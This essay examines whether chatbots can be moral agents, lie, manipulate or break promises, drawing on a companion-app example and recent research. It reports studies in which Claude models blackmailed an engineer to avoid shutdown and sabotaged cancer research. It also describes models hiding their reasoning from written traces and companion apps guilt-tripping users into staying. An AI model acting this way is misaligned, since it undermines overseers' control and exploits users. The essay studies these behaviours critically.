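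The robot also needs moral concepts. Toddlers can act, but they aren't moral agents, because they don't yet have concepts such as wrongness. For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it properly, including in new combinations. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute. A moral agent should be able to distinguish a moral rule from a convention, and recognise that hitting a classmate is a different kind of offence from wearing pyjamas to school.

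Pain is the obvious problem, because the robot has never felt any. But we think about our own pain in one way and other people's in another, and the robot could have the second way of thinking. It could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp wrongness without moral emotions. He compares the case to a blind woman with a device that names the colour of whatever she touches. She can infer a lot about red, but she misses its connections with moods. Semler thinks it would be far too strict to say that she has no concept of red, and points out that she can learn about the moods from other people.

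Responsiveness to moral reasons has several parts. Suppose a man can take a short route home and injure a bystander, or a longer route and injure nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he has to notice the bystander, treat the injury as a reason against the short route, and let that reason affect which route he takes. He must also be disposed to choose differently if the facts were different. For example, someone dividing money between two people should reconsider on learning that one of them has stolen from the other.

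People often notice what matters morally through their feelings, but Semler argues that this is not the only way. We can read about a violation of someone's rights and recognise it as one without feeling anything. Véliz, who compared algorithms to zombies, holds that a moral agent must feel the pull of reasons. But people sometimes act rightly without feeling that pull, or against their feelings, as when an angry parent decides not to shout.

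The last capacity is moral understanding. Semler uses an account by the philosopher Alison Hills, on which someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why it is wrong, give that explanation in their own words, and apply it to similar cases. These are all reasoning abilities. The usual objection is that understanding also requires sharing other people's feelings, with psychopaths as the evidence. Semler replies that psychopaths may behave as they do because they understand morality but aren't moved by it, or because they have trouble controlling their own behaviour.

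Our own experience is a poor guide to other people's. Someone who has been sad can't tell from that what depression is like, and a depressed friend might reasonably resent the suggestion that they could. We understand why it would be wrong to torment an octopus, even though nobody knows what its suffering is like.

This is the weakest part of the argument. Everybody who sympathises with the octopus has felt *some* pain, and Véliz claims only that a moral agent needs a basic sense of pleasure and pain, not experience of every kind. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the claim that one could exist is partly speculative. Semler replies that opponents must explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how stubbing a toe supplies what is missing. That is a fair demand, but opponents could be right even if they can't meet it.

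Even a robot with all four capacities might do nothing. People often help because it feels good or because they would feel guilty if they didn't, and a robot without feelings would have neither motive. Semler replies that few philosophers think people act only because of how it will make them feel. Kant thought that obeying the moral law shouldn't depend on feelings at all. A robot could want other people to be well off, and it might even be less selfish than we are, since it would get no pleasure from satisfying its own desires. This reply depends on the earlier claim that a being without feelings can have desires.

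Semler accepts that the argument won't persuade people who, like Strawson, think responsibility is essentially a matter of emotions such as resentment and guilt. So even if Semler is right about the four capacities, a robot that had them might still be an odd target for Mara's resentment.

### Moral agents that nobody can wrong

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that even if engineers build machines that make moral decisions as well as humans do, preferring a human would not always be prejudice in favour of our own species. It might seem like prejudice because we should be indifferent between two equally good human doctors.

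The machine would differ from a person in at least two respects. A person can be wronged, but Semler assumes that a machine without consciousness could not be. The machine would also have, at most, states that function like a person's emotions but are not felt. Semler thinks these differences matter in decisions that involve relationships and for some forms of responsibility, even though neither means that the machine would reason less well.

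A machine could work out that a widow needed company after the funeral and provide it for the right reason, but it wouldn't grieve with her as a friend could. It is less clear what a nonconscious judge would lack. If nonconscious moral agents existed, opponents of robot judges could no longer object only that robots aren't moral agents. They would have to explain what consciousness adds to sentencing. Perhaps a judge who sentences someone to ten years in prison should know what it is to lose time, but opponents would need to argue for that claim.

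Mara's companion could therefore become a full moral agent and still be unable to miss her. In one way this would make the message about loneliness worse, because the companion would have guilt-tripped her while understanding why that is wrong.

### Do chatbots respond to moral reasons?

Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency* that existing AI systems, including language models, are not moral agents. They lack the mental states that intentional action requires, whether we understand mental states as internal representations or as whatever best makes sense of a system's behaviour. They also have only minimal moral competence. Semler finished this doctoral thesis in January 2025, so the claim about moral competence is worth checking against later research.

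Chatbots look strongest on moral concepts. They use words like "unfair" and "betrayal" correctly in situations nobody has described before. Semler grants that some existing systems can use moral concepts accurately and appropriately, but doubts that this amounts to having them. Chatbots also do well on much of Hills's list, since they are good at tasks like explaining in different words why something was wrong. Responsiveness to reasons is harder to establish. If moral reasons guide a verdict, it should change when, and only when, the morally relevant facts change.

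In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) mainly tested the second half of this. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or declined to give a verdict. A fifth model rewrote the posts in various ways, and two reviewers checked a hundred of the rewrites and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. The researchers also varied how they asked for the verdict on the original posts.

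| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing (the researchers asked again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A short remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3% |
| The order, with the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| The position of the instructions in the prompt | 22.5% |
| The instructions, which the researchers removed | 55.0% |

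The models coped well with trivial details. A sentence about the weather changed hardly more verdicts than asking again did. Rewriting the story in the third person changed 27.3% of them, which is more troubling, although van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that such a rewrite can subtly alter how deliberate an act seems. That excuse isn't available for moving the instructions. The models got the same story and the same instructions, with the instructions in a different place, and GPT-4.1 changed 39% of its verdicts. (Claude 3.7 changed only 11%, so this isn't an unavoidable feature of language models.)

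One post came from a man whose girlfriend gets very anxious after drinking caffeine. She asked him for a cup of Earl Grey, he tried to nudge her out of it, and she was upset. Three of the four models answered that nobody was at fault. The researchers then replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three models blamed him. The remark might be evidence of how he treats her, but it is hard to believe that it settles whether he was at fault.

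Many of the changes came in cases where the models were already unsure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this by asking for a verdict on the same post fifteen times and calculating

NE = −(1 / log K) Σ_k p_k log p_k

K is the number of possible verdicts, here five, and p_k is the share of answers that gave verdict k. The score is 0 if the model always gives the same verdict and 1 if it spreads its answers evenly over all five. A model that gave one verdict twelve times and another three times would score about 0.31. A rewrite had a 15% to 25% chance of changing the verdict when the score was around 0.05, and a 35% to 55% chance when it was 0.4. Verdicts that no one was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts against the other party.

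Adults also waver over hard cases, and their judgment of a story depends partly on how it is told. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva didn't ask people to judge the rewritten posts, so we can't tell from their results how much worse the models are than people. Companies have since replaced these models, and newer ones may be steadier. But four models that reason at length before answering still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers varied how they asked.

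These models responded to moral reasons to some extent, but they also responded to things that aren't reasons. This supports Keshet's complaint that we can't hold a chatbot to its views because they change too much with the wording of a request.

For companions, the most important result comes from the test in which the researchers gave the models a story without instructions. The models mostly offered support and practical advice, and they blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% when the researchers asked for a verdict. The exact figure for the free-form answers is uncertain because another model had to sort them into categories, and human annotators didn't always agree about where they belonged. A kind friend might also start with comfort. But if Mara tells her companion about a quarrel without asking who was in the wrong, it is much less likely to tell her that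 she was.

### Advice, temptation and character

A moral agent also has to do what it judges to be right. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at the AI company Anthropic. They placed its Claude models in fictional situations that gave the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

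The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted very similar temptations, but this only reduced the rate to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values and why it was resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. They then tried training the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This worked as well as the best training on close copies of the test, with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit of its behaviour.

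The model carried something over from advising other people to its own conduct, which looks a bit like moral understanding. On Hills's account, someone who understands why an act is wrong can apply the explanation to a similar case. The result would have counted more against Semler's optimism about machines if only the close copies had worked.

But the findings of Kutasov and colleagues could also mean that the advice mainly taught the model what sort of character it was supposed to be. They suspect that a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned from its original training text, which includes a good deal of science fiction about dangerous machines. When they trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants it to have, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.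 People also learn to be good partly from stories, so this explanation wouldn't rule out understanding, but we can't infer understanding from the improvement alone.

Researchers disagree about how far the effects of such training extend. Kutasov and colleagues found that the improvement survived later training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success with a similar method. Documents about badly behaved AIs made a model worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason at length. Whether the documents described good or bad AIs made no substantial difference in more realistic conversations and tasks. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training can end up with different values because they were earlier trained on different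 documents about how they should behave.

Results from later in the year were discouraging. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes leading models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written in December on behalf of an Anthropic research team, reports that training of this sort often fails to carry over to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently change its behaviour only in a narrow range of contexts.

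People are inconsistent too, and many are patient at work but short-tempered at home. Still, if a colleague has been scrupulously honest about money for ten years, you have good reason to lend her your car. The evidence from 2026 gives much less reason to draw that kind of conclusion about a chatbot. One that is tactful with a grieving user may not be tactful after three hours of conversation in an app that gives it a different name.

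### What has changed since 2023

In 2023, Symons and Abumusab listed ways in which chatbots fall short of adults. Some of that list is now badly out of date.

The clearest example is Tomer Ullman's study of whether language models could keep track of what people believe. In one puzzle, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the model has to work out what someone who can't see inside will think it contains. When Ullman made small changes, such as making the bag transparent, the model failed. That was a useful warning about the models of the time, but it is no longer a reason to think that chatbots can't keep track of what people believe. Obvious failures of this sort have become rarer, as Symons and Abumusab expected.

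They also thought that chatbots couldn't modify their goals or rethink the purpose of their actions, which is now half true. The models that Kutasov and colleagues trained could give up a way of achieving their goal because it was wrong, and chatbots quite often tell users that their plans are bad ideas. It is still doubtful whether a chatbot ever considers what it should care about, because its makers supply most of the reasons it might have for objecting to a goal.

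It has become harder to assess how well chatbots reflect on their reasons. In 2023, a chatbot usually gave its reasons after it had answered. Many models now write out their reasoning first, so the reasons could influence the answer. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that explanations shifted along with verdicts, and they regard the explanations more as rationalisations than as evidence of how the model reached its decision. The written reasoning may also be incomplete. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. A newer chatbot might reflect better on its reasons than an older one and still be harder to check.

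Chatbots' social standing has changed less. Symons and Abumusab point out that people's relations involve status, power and subordination, and that a chatbot playing an assistant or a servant has only a fictional place in those relations. A waiter who insults a customer may lose his job and his colleagues' respect. A company can withdraw a chatbot, but it is hard to see how the chatbot would lose status. A chatbot can still have a lot of influence, as Mara's companion did when it kept her at home.

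Chatbots' lack of a body matters less than it seems. A paralysed man who can type only by moving his eyes can still humiliate his nurse or apologise to her. Chatbots can also now act outside conversation by using software tools, as the models in the blackmail tests did.

The last point of comparison is sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or pain. Symons and Abumusab state that chatbots don't have it, but nobody has a reliable test for it in machines, so it would be safer to say there is no good evidence that they do. If Semler is right, a lack of sentience doesn't by itself rule out moral agency, and chatbots currently differ from adults mostly in how steadily they respond to reasons and whether they can stand by those reasons.

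### Which thing would be the agent?

All these comparisons assume that the chatbot is a single thing. But when Mara talks about "the chatbot", she could mean the language model, a copy of it running on a particular computer, the character she knows, or the app.

The model is an unlikely candidate for moral judgment. Every user talks to the same model, so while it was guilt-tripping Mara, it would also have been helping other people with unrelated tasks, such as tax returns. Symons and Abumusab quote the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who wrote in 2023 that a bare language model "doesn't really know anything", because all it does at bottom is predict sequences. A running copy of the model is an equally unlikely candidate, because a company may use different machines for successive replies, so there might be no single copy that took part in Mara's whole evening.

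In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes that we talk to quasi-agents, which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. These are, roughly, states that explain behaviour in the way that beliefs and desires do, whether or not there is a mind behind them. The quasi-agent is a virtual entity that belongs to a particular thread of conversation and its memory, rather than the abstract model or a piece of hardware. Chalmers draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which a procedure separates office workers' memories of work from their memories of home, so that one body seems to house two people.

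This fits Mara's case, where the thread contained what she had said about her sister and the reply used it. If she deleted the history and started again, the new quasi-agent would know nothing about her, and it would be strange to demand an apology from it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that Chalmers concentrates on the mechanics and largely avoids the more interesting problem of what we are interacting with, which would require some account of experience. The complaint is reasonable if we want to know whether a chatbot has experiences, but we need the mechanics to find out which conversation produced a particular remark.

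Shanahan and two colleagues also suggested in 2023 that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. They illustrated this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot can claim to have thought of an object and answer questions about it without having settled on one. If it is asked to reveal the object and then made to generate that reply again, it may name a different object that fits all its earlier answers. A person who did that would be cheating, because she was supposed to have something in mind.

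The role a chatbot plays can affect its conduct. In one test by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to sabotage cancer research, and it did so much more often when the AI in the story had a randomly chosen name than when the AI was called Claude. The underlying model was the same in both cases, and the rate of sabotage was still fairly high under the name Claude, so we can't attribute good behaviour either to the model alone or entirely to the persona.

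| Candidate | Does it retain what Mara said? | Do other users share it? | What might correct it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | No, the app has to supply the earlier text | Yes | Further training |
| Running copy | Only while it is processing the text | Often | Nothing specific to the copy |
| Conversation thread | Yes | No | An objection from Mara |
| Persona | Only through the thread | Usually | New instructions from the company |
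| App | Yes, in its records | Yes | Changes to any of the above |

A single adult would fill every row of this table. The woman who hurt you yesterday remembers it, has the bad habit, and can try to break it. With a chatbot, the memory is in the thread and most of the habits are in the model. If Mara objects, the replies in her thread may become considerate while the model keeps producing the same kind of remark for other people. If the company retrains the model, it may remove the habit without any part of the system recalling what happened to Mara.

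The app is usually the most sensible thing to examine when judging conduct, because it combines the model, the persona and the memory in the form that people meet. It is a much worse candidate for blame, because it is a product, and people who resent a product tend to end up resenting the company that makes it.

### Blame asks for more than conduct does

Semler's thesis helps to sort these shortfalls. We judge the destruction of a house differently if a man did it than if a giraffe or a gust of wind did. Semler distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be morally wrong, from "responsible" moral agents, who can also be to blame for them. He thinks existing AI systems lack even the first, less demanding status, because they don't act intentionally or respond to moral reasons. The best-developed case for machines as moral agents therefore doesn't support blaming Mara's chatbot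 today.

Several of the shortfalls seem to matter only for blame. If a chatbot can't keep to the reasons it gives, it can't really answer for what it did. If it has no standing to lose and feels no guilt, much of what we do when we blame people has no point. If the company will correct something other than the thread that hurt Mara, no single thing could both admit the wrong and reform. But the message could still be a bad way to treat her. The four-year-old was unkind to his grandmother even though he, too, had a poor grasp of moral reasons and might have forgotten the incident by bedtime.

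A lack of wants and intentions is different, because it could undermine both judgments. The boy at least wanted something. Semler thinks that a system without intentional action can't do wrong, while those who judge the interaction think Mara can complain without first settling whether the system acts intentionally. The evidence about verdicts and character doesn't resolve this disagreement, because how steady a system is doesn't show whether it has intentions.

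Instability makes it harder to justify blaming a chatbot, but it gives us more to criticise in its conduct. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva worry that people will get different moral guidance depending on how well they present themselves. If two women had the same kind of quarrel with a sister but described it differently, a chatbot might tell one that she should apologise and the other that she did nothing wrong. Neither could tell from her own conversation that the advice depended on how she told the story.

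## Whether a chatbot can lie, manipulate or break a promise without intending to

Lying, manipulation and breaking a promise depend on intention to different degrees, so a chatbot with no intentions may be able to commit some of these wrongs but not others. Lying depends on intention most. If a colleague tells you that a two o'clock meeting starts at three, you miss it whether he lied or made a mistake, but he lied only if he knew the right time. Manipulation and false promises also seem to depend partly on what the wrongdoer had in mind, but breaking a promise hardly depends on it at all.

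### Lying

On the usual definition, someone lies if she tells another person something she believes to be false and intends him to believe it. Some philosophers drop the intention to deceive, because a witness can lie to a court that already knows the truth. Nearly all of them still require a liar to assert something she believes to be false.

It is doubtful that chatbots assert anything. On a view that comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, asserting something commits you to giving reasons for it when asked, or else backing down. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that a language model never takes on such commitments, because its users decide whether an output is correct, only people are accountable for the output, and the output has no standing until somebody relies on it. Fenoglio doesn't think better models would change this, because a speaker makes commitments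 only if others can challenge and penalise her and she loses something when they stop accepting her word, and no test of a model's abilities could show that it is in that position. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could put a machine in that position.

Chatbots already meet part of this standard. If Mara challenges what her companion has told her, it will defend the claim or withdraw it. But unlike a person, it loses nothing by being wrong. That is a reason to deny that chatbots assert things in the full sense, although a user who asks one when a museum closes will still take the answer as a report of the closing time.

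The evidence about belief is a little more favourable to the idea that chatbots could lie. Fenoglio cites studies in which models could estimate, to some extent, what they knew, and could describe tendencies that they had acquired in training. If a model can represent the right answer and gives a different one, "lie" is no longer an absurd word for it. (Fenoglio replies that a model can track its own states without committing itself to anything.)

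However, Mara's companion probably didn't lie when it told her that it would be lonely. A lie would require it to believe that it wouldn't be lonely, and there is no sign that it held a view either way. It more likely said so because the sentence suited the character it was playing.

A person can also lie through a chatbot. If an employee writes "I'll be so lonely without you" for the app to display, knowing that the program can't be lonely but wanting users to believe the line, the employee is lying. If he expects them to take it as part of a game, it is fiction. Nobody at the company had the generated reply in mind, so nobody there lied to Mara that evening. A statement is a lie only if the chatbot, or a person who chose the words, intended to deceive.

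### Indifference to the truth

A waiter who tells every table that the fish is excellent without having tasted it isn't lying, because for all he knows it is. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this sort of talk bullshit, and Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes the passage in which he distinguishes it from lying. A lie misrepresents the facts or the speaker's beliefs about them, while bullshit may be true but misrepresents what the speaker is up to.

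The post takes its title from a 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who apply Frankfurt's idea to language models. They distinguish soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind because it doesn't intend to tell the truth. Either it has no intentions, or its intentions come from a design meant to produce convincing text. They consider hard bullshit possible too, because the program's function is to seem like an ordinary speaker, and a function might count as a kind of intention.

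The first half of the argument, that chatbots don't care about the truth, isn't enough to show that their answers are bullshit. A pocket calculator doesn't care about the truth either, but nobody calls its answers bullshit, because its makers built it to give correct ones. Whether a chatbot's answers are bullshit therefore depends on whether the company built it to be correct or only to sound plausible. That is partly an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

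Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has some relevant figures. It asks models factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and calculates a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate excludes correct answers and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. In November 2026 it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The lowest rate Artificial Analysis lists is 4%, for two of Google's Gemini 4 models. Those two declined to answer, or gave only a partial answer, on about 24 of every 25 questions that they didn't get right. That behavior is hard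 to describe as indifference to the truth, so the charge of indifference can't hold equally for all language models.

In April, GPT-5.5 had a rate of 86% but was also the most accurate model, answering 57% of questions correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). It gave wrong answers to 86% of the remaining 43%, or about 37 of every 100 questions overall. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest at 8%, and a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score zero. The April and November figures don't measure progress, because the firm removed questions that had become too easy between those months.

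More importantly, the rate doesn't distinguish a bluff from an honest mistake. A model that repeats a false date from its training text gets the same mark as one that makes a date up. The rate also doesn't show what a model believes, so it is no evidence of lying. And it covers only factual questions, so a model that is accurate about dates might still tell Mara that it will miss her.

The figures support a more modest criticism. Someone who asks about a drug dose needs to know whether the answer is a guess. A chatbot that presents guesses as facts treats her badly, whether or not the chatbot or its designers intend to.

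### Seeming human

A chatbot can also mislead people without making a false statement. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) lists features that encourage people to see a chatbot as human, including the word "I", phrases like "I understand" and "I feel", names, voices and emojis. Deception is among the main worries in the 22 studies reviewed, although some researchers defend human-like design because it may support people's wellbeing or include users whom a formal interface would put off. A meta-analysis described in the review found that such features have, on average, a small positive effect on how people respond to a chatbot socially.

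They might lead a user to believe falsely that she is talking to a person or, if she knows she is talking to a program, that it has feelings for her. A notice that says "You are chatting with an AI" corrects only the first belief. Mara already knows that her companion is an app, so the notice would give her no new information.

It is hard to know how many users hold the second belief, because some are only pretending. In *All too human?*, Shevlin thinks many users' reports sound sincere, and cites a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which two-thirds of respondents at least partly agreed that ChatGPT was conscious. Partly agreeing with a survey statement is weak evidence of a belief someone would act on, and Shevlin accepts that the data are sparse and that many users fall somewhere between pretending and believing. Even so, a company could not reasonably assume that all its customers are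 pretending.

People can be deceived without anyone intending it. A hoverfly's stripes make birds mistake it for a wasp, though the fly has no plan to fool them. We don't blame the fly, but designers choose a chatbot's voice and manner of speaking. They can know that these features will lead many users to false conclusions, even if they don't want that to happen. If they keep the features because attached users stay longer, the users have a fair complaint.

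This doesn't make everything human-like deceptive. A satnav could call itself "I" without misleading drivers. But a companion chatbot that claims to need its user can mislead, because some users will believe it and plan their time around it. The chatbot's intention is irrelevant here, and the designers needn't have meant to deceive anyone, but it matters what they knew or should have known. Calling this deception also assumes that the users' belief is false. As Shevlin points out, if chatbots really had some of the mental states that users attribute to them, those users wouldn't be deceived. Shevlin considers it very unlikely that current chatbots have conscious states.

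### Manipulation

Manipulation doesn't require deception, since true statements can make someone feel guilty enough to stay home. On some accounts, a manipulator must intend to get his way by bypassing the other person's judgment, for example by making her feel guilty about something she has every right to do. By that standard, nobody manipulated Mara if neither the chatbot nor anyone at the company intended to do that.

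Other accounts of manipulation require less. The philosopher Michael Klenk has argued that manipulation is a careless kind of influence. The manipulator wants a certain effect and uses whatever produces it, without caring whether it gives the other person a good reason. A salesman might bring up a customer's dying mother because doing so tends to close sales. He may never have thought about the customer's judgment, and if a sound argument had closed more sales, he would have used that.

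This account suits chatbots better, but it still requires something to be aiming at an effect. If a company rewards its model for long conversations, the training will favour replies that keep people talking, whether or not the replies give people a reason to stay. That looks very much like what the salesman does. But if the model only picked up the line about loneliness from romantic fiction, nothing was aimed at keeping Mara at home, and even the carelessness account might not count the reply as manipulation.

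De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) give the most detailed evidence on what companions do when users try to leave, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. People said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in two other collections. The share was above half in some of the longest conversations, so the most involved users are also the most likely to say goodbye.

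The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, and said goodbye. Two of the researchers read the 1,200 replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six types: suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, hinting at something they would miss, implying that their leaving would hurt the chatbot, pressing them with questions, ignoring the goodbye, and refusing to let them go.

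The researchers found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app. Their reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to about 31%.

The two readers agreed almost perfectly, but their categories were broad. The most common type, about a third of the manipulative replies, suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A nice friend might also say "You're leaving already?" On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some of those may be possessive because their fans like them that way. Replika offers a single companion, so it is closer to Mara's case.

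To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for fifteen minutes with "Jessie", a companion running on GPT-4. They then said goodbye, as instructed, and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from an imaginary app that ended with one of these replies, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

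| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
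| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did, but often they were just taking longer to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written again, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were going. Many were being polite, including one who answered a series of pleas by telling Jessie, "You have been more than enough."

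The hint that there was more to say kept participants in the conversation by making them curious. Anger explained some of the extra messages, as when people told Jessie off, but not the extra time. Guilt explained none of the effect, and enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. The plea, the closest to what Mara's companion wrote, kept people only about 26 seconds longer.

Guilt might still work on Mara. The participants had known Jessie for only fifteen minutes and were in a paid study, while Mara has confided in her companion for many evenings. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to need a closer bond. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, but we can't infer much from that about a relationship that has lasted for months.

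The ratings in the last column are more troubling than the delays. People resented the plea and the grabbed arm, and were more inclined to quit, warn others about the app and think the company deserved to be sued. The hint kept people longest and provoked no more resentment than a neutral goodbye, although people rated it as more manipulative. A company that considered only complaints and cancellations would therefore drop the pleas and keep the hint.

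De Freitas and colleagues define the apps' manipulative tactics partly as attempts to override a user's wish to leave, which suggests an intention, but they could judge only the text. They leave open whether the replies came from the companies' instructions, from training or from a side effect of training, and whether the designers knew. If manipulation requires an intention, they counted messages that *would* be manipulative if somebody meant them that way. If carelessness is enough, we need to know what the companies were rewarding in training. One could find out by comparing the same model before and after a company trains it to hold people's attention.

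The carelessness account seems better for products of this kind. Mara objects that the message influenced her without giving her a good reason to stay, and she would still object if the designers had never thought about guilt and had only wanted longer conversations. So the verdict requires that the designers, or the training they set up, aimed at keeping her there, but not that the chatbot intended anything or that the designers intended to manipulate.

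### "I will always be here"

Suppose Mara's companion had also told her, "I will always be here." People can break promises without bad intentions, as when someone forgets to pick up a friend from the station. A promise can also bind someone who never meant to keep it. A man who borrows money while planning to disappear still owes it. So a chatbot's lack of intentions doesn't by itself show that it can't break a promise.

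Fenoglio's account of commitment is more convincing for promises than for lying, because a promise is mostly a matter of being answerable for what you said. But a promise has to bind somebody, and if the companion vanished, Mara would have nothing left to hold to its word. The companion also never had any control over whether it would be there, like a tenant who tells a guest she can stay in the flat for ever when the landlord could sell it next month.

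The tenant's words don't bind the landlord, but a shop assistant who promises a refund can bind the shop because he speaks for it. A helpdesk chatbot that promises a refund is in much the same position, since customers reasonably take its answer as the company's. "I will always be here" is harder to understand as a company's promise to keep a service running, especially when a romantic character says it late at night. Mara would have a better claim that the company had promised her something if it had used the same sentence in its advertisements.

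It is also unclear what would count as keeping the promise. When Replika suspended erotic role play in January 2023, the app still worked, so in one sense the companions were still there, but Shevlin quotes a user who said that "the person I knew is gone." That user had counted on a particular character, which a company can change with an update while keeping the same name and face.

Smaller promises are easier to assess. If a companion chatbot says it will remind Mara to ring her sister on Sunday, and the app has a calendar, she can tell whether it kept its promise. If it didn't, it has let her down in an ordinary way, as a faulty alarm clock might, although an alarm clock makes no promises. Strictly speaking, perhaps the chatbot didn't make one either, but she relied on what it told her. A companion shouldn't offer reminders if the app can't deliver them.

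The same goes for "I will always be here". The chatbot's statement gives the company obligations even if neither the company nor the chatbot has promised anything. Suppose your guest tells your neighbour she can keep her caravan in your field for as long as she likes. You didn't say this, so you aren't bound by it. But if you watch her sell her parking space because of what your guest said, and say nothing, you have treated her badly.

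## What chatbots do to close relationships

In most of the cases so far, the user has been the one with a complaint. But a companion chatbot that kept its promises and never made anyone feel guilty could still do damage by changing what people expect from one another. Symons and Abumusab call this social harm, meaning damage to relationships, norms or institutions that we can't always break down into harm to particular people.

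One of Symons and Abumusab's examples is CarynAI, a chatbot version of the Snapchat influencer Caryn Marjorie, who sold it as a "virtual girlfriend" for a dollar a minute. In May 2023 it had about 1,000 customers, and Marjorie expected eventually to sign up around 20,000 of her 1.8 million followers. Ethicists would normally check whether the customers knew what they were paying for, whether their messages were private, and who owned the rights to Marjorie's likeness. Symons and Abumusab think something could still be wrong even if all the answers were satisfactory. Their explanation is mostly about sex robots. People who get used to a partner with no needs of its own may find human partners too much trouble and make less effort to find or keep one. Marriage and dating could then change even for people who had never used a robot.

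An individualist, who thinks that only harm to persons counts, will object that no one is worse off, since the customers are content, Marjorie makes money, and nobody has a right to a date. Symons and Abumusab concede that sex robots would be a good thing from a purely libertarian point of view. They answer the individualist only in a footnote, where they assume that the view either undermines itself or gives indirect reasons to care about social goods.

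A product can harm people indirectly by weakening something they share. Suppose a village holds a dance every Friday, and then television gives everyone a good reason to stay in on some Fridays. Eventually too few people come to cover the cost of the hall, and the dances end. This harms the people who never wanted to miss a dance, and also many of those who stayed in, if they liked having a dance to go to when they felt like it. Yet nobody did anything wrong by watching television. An individualist can therefore accept much of what Symons and Abumusab say, provided she also counts harm to people who don't use the product.

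### If nobody felt lonely

Symons and Sanwoolu argue in *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts* that replacing human company with chatbots would be a loss even if everyone were satisfied. They imagine a future in which chatbots have ended loneliness, public health has improved, and people prefer their chatbots to human company. They argue that this world would lack the special obligations that particular people have to each other. A father owes his own daughter things that he doesn't owe to every child, whereas his duty not to steal is the same towards everyone. They think these obligations are part of what makes close relationships valuable, and that software can't have them.

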